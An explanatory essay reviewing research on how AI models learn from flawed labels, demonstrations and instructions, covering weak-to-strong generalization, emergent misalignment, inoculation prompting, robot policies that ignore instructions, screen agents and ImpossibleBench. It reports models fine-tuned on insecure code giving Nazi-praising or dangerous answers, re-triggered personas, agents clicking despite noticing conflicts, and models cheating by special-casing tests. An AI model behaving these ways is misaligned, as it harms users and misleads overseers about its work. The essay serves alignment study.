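An AI whose objective is real strawberries can also use her evaluations, but as evidence. If it discovers that a design would fool her, it has a reason to ignore her approval of that design. If its objective were her approval, the same discovery would be a reason to build the design. Similarly, if the thermometer in the nurse's fridge is stuck at 4°C, a robot should replace it if its objective is to keep the insulin cold, but leave it alone if its objective is a reading of 4°C.

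This argument applies to systems that act to obtain good labels. A program that only predicts labels has no incentive to cause them, however well it models the labeller. The danger arises when designers have another system maximise those predictions, or reward a system directly for button presses. A trained network also won't necessarily adopt the best predictor of its labels as a goal, so it matters what networks learn from flawed labels in practice.

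### Strong students and weak teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, was an early attempt to find out. They had weaker language models label data and trained stronger ones on those labels, mistakes included. The weaker models stood in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The stronger models generally did better than the weaker ones that had labelled their data, though not as well as when they were trained on correct labels.

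Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model would already understand the task, so that the labels would only have to bring this understanding out. For example, a student that already has the concept of a strawberry needs to learn only that its teacher wants strawberries. It should then be able to disagree with the teacher when the teacher is wrong, and the researchers thought that adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective might encourage this. They also expected the right concept to come naturally to the model, so that training wouldn't need to change the model much.

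However, the training objective still rewards the student for matching the labels, and a weak model makes many of its mistakes for reasons that a stronger one can learn. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a mathematical analysis to trace the main limits on the student to the weak teacher and the training objective. It recommends avoiding excessive training, which makes the student overfit the teacher's labels. It also proves that, for one class of problems and under certain assumptions, the student can outperform the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that copies every label never disagrees with its teacher, so the theorem guarantees no improvement in that case.

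Strong students therefore don't have to copy a weak teacher's errors, but they may if training continues long enough. This roughly matches the strawberry calculation, in which a steady saving in bits eventually outweighs the right concept's fixed head start. Neither paper used people as teachers, though, and people's mistakes may be easier or harder for a model to learn.

### The same code after a different request

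Labels can also mislead a model about who is producing the examples. The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues' 2025 study of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (further trained) helpful language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

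Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the datasets, two of which were controls:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same tasks | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security | The same insecure code | No |

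Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original effect was 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The assistant's answers are the same in the insecure and educational datasets, so the difference in results must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational requests give an innocent reason for the code. Somebody who writes security flaws for a teacher is being helpful, while somebody who slips them into a customer's program is probably malicious or careless.

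Nadaf calls this the inference account, in which the model treats the training data as evidence about who wrote it. In the rival accumulation account, the changes that help a model write insecure code happen to affect its other behaviour too. To test the two accounts, Nadaf had a model with 14 billion parameters read identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. This revealed a pattern in the model's internal activity that depended on who was supposed to be speaking. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. This is some support for the inference account, but it would be more convincing if blocking the pattern hadn't also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour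 in the training data.

The educational control didn't work in Nadaf's model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure data and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational data, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf found that the request did have an effect at the first step of training, when the insecure data pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets gave.

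The basic effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code increased misalignment on all six benchmarks, including by 13.4 percentage points on a general test of alignment and 23.1 points on a test of deception. It also cites earlier work that found no effect in an open model, Qwen3-32B. Some of the damage in open models may have little to do with intentions. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code cut the coherence of a Qwen3 model's answers from 98.8 to 51.2 out of 100, and training on secure code cut it even further, to 45.6.

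The control concealed a problem even where it had seemed to work. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data seven times, and the models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added a sentence about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate and the answer would contain no intentional errors, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code did almost equally well with and without the addition. GPT-4o showed much less of this effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers after the educational training. In GPT-4.1, at least, the models still learned to give misaligned answers despite the benign requests in the training data, but did so mainly in situations that resembled those requests.

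### Inoculation prompting

If a request can change what bad examples teach, designers can add such a request on purpose. Two groups published this idea in October 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. They added an instruction that requested or described the unwanted behaviour during training, and removed the instruction afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted a model to learn only one of these habits. The table shows how often a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, displayed each habit without the other in later tests where it was told to be concise.

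| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral instruction | 2% | 0% |
| An instruction to respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| An instruction to use capitals | 0% | 96% |

With the neutral instruction, the model learned both habits. With the Spanish instruction, it usually wrote English in capitals, although it had seen no examples of that in training. This rate fell from 75% to 35% when the researchers left the request to be concise out of the test prompt.

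Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the habit less surprising. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, and a model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish a high probability. In the strawberry calculation, the instruction supplies the extra bits, so the model's general behaviour doesn't have to change. Adding a note to every scene that this labeller counts plastic strawberries as real might do the same for her ten mistakes.

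Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a test that comes close to that. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using reviews selected so that those mentioning ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 0 to 2. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. After ordinary training, the model relied on whether a review mentioned ambience. When they added an instruction saying that reviews in the ambience category have higher scores, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Similar instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the instruction had to describe the actual pattern.

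Wichers and colleagues note that designers usually try to improve flawed supervision until it matches the task. Their own method instead changes the instructions to match the flawed supervision, so the description fits the examples better but describes what the designers want less accurately. In one coding experiment, every training solution cheated by passing the one visible check without solving the problem. Even so, with the two best of the four changed instructions, called inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems after training than before.

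The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that normally cause it, and misaligned answers became much rarer with all three. The models still wrote insecure code, so they had learned the narrow behaviour without most of the broader misalignment. A placebo instruction that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention flawed code made no difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that when a production model learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, inoculation cut the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

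Inoculation depends on whether the model can act on the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that the best prompts were generally those that brought out the bad behaviour most strongly before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. Riché and colleagues failed to inoculate one model against writing in a cipher it didn't know and another against hate speech it refused to produce. They had more success with an adapter, a small addition to the network, which they trained to have the unwanted trait, attached while the model learned the task, and then removed. Across nine tests, adapters gave the best trade-offs between keeping the good trait and suppressing the bad one, but the results were too uncertain to show how much better they were.

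Small changes in wording can also matter more than their meaning would suggest. In a test of flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Tan and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers from another model that had been instructed to love owls. After training, the share of answers in which the trained model named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to love birds didn't prevent this, but an instruction to *hate* owls did. Mentioning owls seems to have mattered more than the attitude towards them in the instruction.

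### When the suppressed lesson comes back

The same insensitivity to meaning causes the method's most serious failure. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious and evil. In later tests, harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. They had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could have this effect, and that the educational models also gave some misaligned answers if the user mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. They concluded that the educational requests had been a kind of inoculation.

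In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the test included that same instruction, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona at a substantial rate. With a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to the original brought the persona back.

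Other researchers have found the same confusion between an instruction and its opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the inoculation prompts, and negating the prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity that different prompts cause in a model. The closer a prompt's activity was to that of the inoculation prompt, the more strongly the prompt revived the suppressed behaviour. This similarity predicted the revival better than comparisons of the prompts' text did.

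The problem is smaller in some conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions with an inoculation prompt. When later given that exact prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, it gave none with harmless or opposite prompts. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data also helped. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia test on Qwen3-32B, a model that had shown little of the problem in the original study, and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 with a harmless prompt. The repeat used a single training run and eight questions.

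The experiments show that a description attached to an example can change what a model learns from it, even when the example stays the same. For the robot recordings that wrongly call an orange crate red, designers could therefore add a note to the whole collection saying that this worker calls orange crates red, instead of correcting each label. They would need to know about the habit, but they wouldn't have to find every label it affected. Tan and colleagues tested a similar approach on a dataset in which an odd string of characters marked the insecure code. An instruction saying that the assistant was malicious only when the user's message contained "an unusual token" largely stopped the string from triggering misaligned answers later, although the instruction didn't identify the string or the bad examples. The risk is that the robot might return to the worker's old mistake if a later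 user writes something that resembles the note, even a reminder that this worker does *not* call orange crates red.

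## What current systems do when words and examples conflict

Robot policies rarely get a new demonstration along with an instruction. People train a policy on thousands of recorded demonstrations, then give it only camera images and words. The demonstrations still affect what the robot does through the tendencies the policy learned in training, which may conflict with a new instruction.

Suppose a robot has trained on hundreds of recordings of an orange crate being put on the top shelf. A worker asks it to shelve a green toolbox on the floor. The request conflicts with the robot's training but not with anything in the room. The robot should shelve the toolbox, because last month's recordings are poor evidence of what this worker wants today.

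If the worker instead asks for a red crate and there isn't one, the words conflict with the scene. Shelving the orange crate is then sensible, but a robot that ignored the instruction would do the same out of habit. Unlike the toolbox test, this test therefore can't distinguish a robot that works out what the worker means from one that hardly uses the words.

### Robots that hardly need the instruction

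In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on images alone. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also had the instructions. They attribute the small gap to how people collect robot data. An operator usually sets up a scene and performs one task in it repeatedly, so a policy can learn to open a cabinet whenever one is in view.

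The researchers repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in four groups:

| Group of tasks | Success with instructions | Success with images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task. The Goal group has ten tasks in the same scene, so a policy that picked one at random would succeed about a tenth of the time, which is almost exactly this policy's success rate.

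Bayes' rule shows why the instructions mattered so little elsewhere. Lian and colleagues write the ideal policy as:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) ÷ p(ℓ | v)

- a is the action, v is what the camera sees, and ℓ is the instruction.
- p(a | v) is the probability of the action given the scene alone, which plays the part of the robot's habit.
- p(ℓ | a, v) is the probability of the instruction given both the scene and the action.
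- p(ℓ | v) is the probability of the instruction given the scene alone.

If the cabinet scene always came with "Open the cabinet" in training, the last two probabilities are both 1 and cancel out, leaving only the habit. The information an instruction adds about the action is at most the policy's uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, which is 0 bits if the scene has one task and log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits if it has ten equally common ones. More recordings of the same kind don't help, as with the repeated crate lifts.

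To counter this, Lian and colleagues added a training objective that favours internal representations of actions when they make the instruction easier to predict than the scene alone does. On a separate set of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

A policy that ignores its instructions can still score highly if the test scenes look like the training scenes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined policies that scored above 90% on the ordinary LIBERO tests. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm still fetched the salad dressing, along nearly the same path. When they swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on nothing.

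These are individual examples, and Zhou and colleagues don't give rates for them, but they did measure what happened when they moved the target. The policies OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual position in the simulator, and the newer π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4.

The arm that ignored "xxx" was repeating the demonstrated movement rather than pursuing the demonstrated target. A robot pursuing that target would have looked for the salad dressing, but this one reached for the soup or for empty space.

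### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran the toolbox test on a large scale. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that pair familiar scenes with new instructions. The robot might have to fetch something that had only ever been in the background. All the instructions were feasible, so the right response was to follow them. The researchers also counted how often each policy did the old task anyway:

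| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A policy might fail a new task because it lacks the skill. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scene in one group of tasks and left the instructions unchanged. The average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The old target had therefore been drawing the policies away from tasks they could do, though the remaining failures suggest that the policies also lacked skill.

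Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, needs no change to the policy itself. The robot computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

action = action without words + ω × (action with words − action without words)

If ω (omega) is 1, this gives the policy's normal action. Suppose the policy would move the arm 10 cm left with no instruction and 4 cm left when told to fetch the toolbox on the right, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. Setting ω to 2 doubles that shift to 12 cm, and the arm moves 2 cm right. The researchers used 1.5 for π0.5. The better of two versions, which gets the no-instruction action from a separately trained policy, raised π0.5's completion rate on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered its rate on the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%.

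In effect, the guidance makes a robot give more weight to the description. That helps when the worker wants the toolbox. But the guidance amplifies a mistaken word as much as a correct one, so with a red crate nearby, it would make the robot more likely to shelve the wrong crate.

The same team also tested π0.5 on a real arm. They gave it 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and varied how many it saw of the others. The table adds up the results for four of these less familiar tasks, with ten trials each:

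| Demonstrations of each less familiar task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Just two demonstrations of another task in the same scene had more effect than the guidance alone. The numbers are small, but they fit the results from LIBERO's Goal group. A policy learns to use instructions when its training includes scenes that require them.

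*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a report by the robot maker AgiBot's research team, suggests that large amounts of varied data may help. The team's model predicts what the scene will look like after the robot acts, then works out the movements needed to get there. It was trained on up to 30,000 hours of robot recordings. In unfamiliar surroundings, it correctly interpreted references to objects, colours, shapes and positions in at least 90% of trials. The team also reports that the model followed explicit instructions that contradicted what it had already started doing or what people usually do in such a scene, but the evidence for this is demonstrations the company chose, not a measured success rate. A robot like this would probably fetch the toolbox, but if the worker wrote the wrong colour, accurate colour recognition would also lead it to the red crate.

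### When the words recall a place

Some policies respond to a new instruction but go to the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same, requested a different object in it, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of the six policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location of the old task. The other three (π0, π0-FAST and, usually, π0.5) went to where the requested object had been during training, although it was now somewhere else.

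For these three, an object's name works something like a pointer to where the object was during training. In the vial case, this could cause an accident even if the nurse made no mistake. If the insulin had always been in the left-hand tray during training, and someone had since put saline there, a robot told to chill the insulin might take the saline. It would be responding to the instruction, but going to the tray it had learned from the old demonstrations.

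In another test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of the policies almost always went to the old location, while π0.5 reached the object in its new location in 42 of 200 runs. To find out why, they looked at the network's attention, which is how one part of the network draws information from another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name to its new location rose from 0% to 30%. The network contained information about where the bottle was, but the arm usually went to the old location.

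In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement by two routes. On one, the parts of the network that process the image read the instruction, and the parts that control the arm then read the result. On the other, the parts that control the arm read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the arm reached the moved object, leaving out cases where it might have gone there out of habit:

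| Route blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

The route through the image guides the arm to the object, and the direct route pulls it back to the old location. Ordinary tests would never expose this problem, because the two routes agree in the original scenes. Blocking the direct route in those scenes made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

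This is a problem for the guidance in LIBERO-CF, which amplifies every effect of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues amplify the first route and subtract the second. Their method raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% on a set of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, with little loss of performance on the original tasks.

The choice of objects may explain why π0.5 usually followed the new words here but usually did the old task in LIBERO-CF. π0.5 could recall a location from the words only if it had learned to fetch that object somewhere, and many of the LIBERO-CF instructions were about objects it had never had to fetch.

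Policies also respond to some words much more than others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered each one's instruction. They used a synonym or a more general word, reversed a direction such as "left", named an object that wasn't there, or deleted the instruction. They then copied internal activity from a run with the original instruction into a run with the altered one, one layer at a time. If copying a layer's activity changed the error in the predicted movement, that layer was using the altered words.

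π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a policy from the chipmaker Nvidia, both reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, and comparatively weakly to absent objects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. So if GR00T carried on in a storeroom without a red crate, the likeliest reason is that the noun made little difference to it, rather than that it had interpreted the mistake.

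The evidence for π0.5 is weaker because the researchers relied partly on a faster approximation of this method, which closely matched the full version for GR00T but not for π0.5. The policies also never moved a robot. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they can show that a word influenced the predicted movement but not that the policy understood the word.

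### Robots with false instructions

ConflictVLA-Bench mostly tests conflicts between an instruction and the scene. Hou and colleagues made its 2,826 tasks by altering familiar LIBERO instructions, and half of the tasks include a prompt to check the premise. When an instruction named an absent object, robot policies often carried on with the original task. Without the prompt, they also completed the original task in 69.9% of runs on average when the instruction contradicted itself, and in about 51% when it was wrong about where something was.

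This behaviour seems to fit the view that the demonstrated target determines the objective, but the policies had been trained on the original task, so they could simply be repeating what they learned. LIBERO-CF gives some reason to suspect this, because π0.5, which completed the original task most often when the premise was false, also usually did the old task when the new instruction was clear.

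Even when the robot failed, it seldom simply stopped, a pattern that Hou and colleagues call failed persistence. In runs that failed only with the false instruction, the gripper still approached the original object 59% to 74% as closely, on average, as in the successful run, depending on the policy. Its movements shrank by only 13% to 37%, compared with 100% for a robot that stood still. Individual runs varied widely, so some failures may have been closer to stopping.

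A fairer test of whether a robot can interpret a false instruction would make the intended object different from the one the robot would pick out of habit. For example, researchers could train a policy to shelve a blue box in a certain room, then have somebody lift an orange crate there and ask for "the red crate". If the robot shelved the orange crate instead of the blue box, it would have used the demonstration rather than habit. None of these robot studies gives the policy a new demonstration along with the false instruction.

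### Screen agents and the red button

Screen agents are AI systems that operate phones and computers by clicking, scrolling and typing. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave them mistaken instructions. In one example, the agent is told to click the red button, but every button on the screen is blue. This is close to the storeroom with no red crate. The main difference is that the agent has no demonstration to go on, only the words and the screen.

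The researchers started with valid instructions from existing collections and had language models introduce one conflict into each. In some, the mistake was about the screen. In others, the instruction contradicted itself, such as telling the agent to click "delete" to save a file. The only correct response was to stop and report the conflict. The table gives results for two well-known models on the mistakes about the screen, with and without a prompt to check that the instruction made sense:

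| Model | Stopped, ordinary prompt | Stopped, told to check | Success on valid instructions, ordinary prompt | Success on valid instructions, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 48.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 42.2% | 69.7% | 67.2% |

The extra prompt made both models stop far more often, with little or no loss of performance on valid instructions. The models could evidently detect many of the conflicts but seldom acted on them without a reminder. Huang and colleagues also found that some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway.

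In models whose internal activity they could change, the researchers found one pattern that distinguished conflicting instructions from valid ones and another that distinguished stopping from clicking. When the conflict pattern appeared, they added the stopping pattern, and they also kept the prompt. Qwen3-VL-32B then stopped for 71.4% of mistakes about the screen, up from 7.4%, while its success rate on valid instructions fell by only one percentage point. When the researchers added the stopping pattern all the time in a smaller Qwen model, it also stopped on many valid tasks, and its success rate on valid tasks fell from 70.8% to 46.2%.

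An agent may not always be right to stop. Suppose a form has two blue buttons, "Save" and "Cancel", and the user asks for "the red Save button". Almost anyone would click "Save", but this scoring would count that as a failure. If there are six blue buttons and the user says only "the red button", the agent can't tell which one the user means, so it should stop. It should also stop if the obvious button sends a payment, since a wrong click might be impossible to undo.

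The same objection applies to instructions that contradict themselves. In one example, the user asks the agent to click the back arrow to reply to an email. The purpose is clear and only the button is wrong, as with the nurse who wants insulin kept cold and carries the wrong vials. The benchmark counts it as a failure if the agent clicks "Reply", which is what the user wanted, just as it does if an agent clicks "delete" to save a file, which could destroy the user's work.

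It also doesn't show how often agents made a sensible correction. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5 carried on in about 74% of the cases with a mistake about the screen, but this means only that it chose the type of action the original instruction required, such as a click. It might have clicked the button the user probably meant or a different one. There is also no real user whose intention could settle the matter, because a language model wrote the mistakes. Stopping to explain the problem is close to what an agent should do on the view that disagreement calls for questions. The low scores show that the agents seldom did this, but they don't show which of the other views the agents' clicks resembled.

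### Conflicting examples in a prompt

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples serve as demonstrations, and they can conflict with one another or with what the model learned in training.

In 2022, Min and colleagues found that randomly labeling the examples barely reduced models' accuracy on many classification tasks. Those models seemed to learn the topic, format and possible labels from the examples, but little about which label went with which input. Wei and colleagues changed labels more systematically in 2023, and larger models could learn the new rule from the examples, according to *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The larger models therefore behaved more as though the examples determined the objective.

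When a model can't do a task without examples, a single bad example can make it perform much worse. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had models infer an unknown arithmetic operation. A prompt might contain "3 ? 4 = 7" and "2 ? 6 = 8", from which the model should conclude that the question mark means plus. The researchers then changed one example so that it followed another rule, such as "5 ? 3 = 15". In a second task, models had to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat".

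One wrong example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight examples were right. When the wrong example caused the model Qwen3-4B to change a right answer to a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the wrong example's rule 81% of the time.

This is far from weighing the evidence properly. Suppose a learner considers only plus and times, and assumes that each example independently has a 10% chance of following the wrong rule. Each example favours the rule it follows by 9 to 1. With seven examples for plus and one for times, the odds for plus are 9⁷ ÷ 9, or about 531,000 to 1, so the learner should practically ignore the times example.

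Jiao and colleagues found traces of both rules in the models' middle layers, but only the late layers clearly favored one. Some parts of the networks gave too much weight to examples in certain positions, which helps explain why the damage from a wrong example depended on its position. Disabling a few of these parts improved performance by over 10%. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems.

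Correct examples can also make models less accurate. Qiu and colleagues had models judge whether sentences were positive or negative. Every example came with a written instruction to do sentiment analysis, which matched the task the examples showed. The researchers then rewrote some of the 32 examples and changed their labels to match. For instance, "I can say … that this film is wonderful", labeled positive, became "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", labeled negative. The new labels were correct, but the rewritten examples made models less accurate on ordinary sentences. Some models did worse than they had with no examples.

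Qiu and colleagues measure an example's usefulness by its effect on errors:

usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it

A correct example can have a negative score if it is unlike the cases the model will have to judge. Too many sentences with "can't say" may lead the model to expect a reversed meaning where there isn't one. Adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were, also tended to lower accuracy. The effect was generally larger for smaller models, harder tasks and higher proportions of altered examples. The models included recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

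The same could happen in the storeroom. If a worker demonstrates only with cracked crates, which need an unusual grip, the demonstrations are accurate, but the robot may handle undamaged crates worse than it would have with the written instruction alone.

### Tests that contradict a specification

Programmers often describe what a program should do in a written specification and also give examples, in the form of unit tests that pair particular inputs with the outputs they should produce. ImpossibleBench, released by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in 2025, changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that no program can both pass them and satisfy the specification. A model that passes must have departed from the specification. The paper calls this cheating and reports that leading models of the time often did it.

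A model can pass a test without following the target that the test demonstrates. Suppose the specification asks for a function that adds two numbers, and a test expects 2 + 2 to give 5. A model might treat the test as evidence of what the programmer wants and infer that the function should always add an extra 1. Or it might write a function that returns 5 when both inputs are 2 and adds correctly otherwise, which passes the test but ignores what it might imply about other sums. This second behaviour is closer to that of the AI that aims for the labeller's button, because the function matches the demonstrated target only where somebody checks.

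The benchmark treats the specification as correct, which is reasonable for a test of cheating. In ordinary work, the specification may be wrong. A programmer may have changed the tests after a customer asked for something different and forgotten to update the description. Reporting the contradiction would be useful whether the specification or the tests were wrong, whereas quietly special-casing the test would hide the mistake from the only person who could say which was right.
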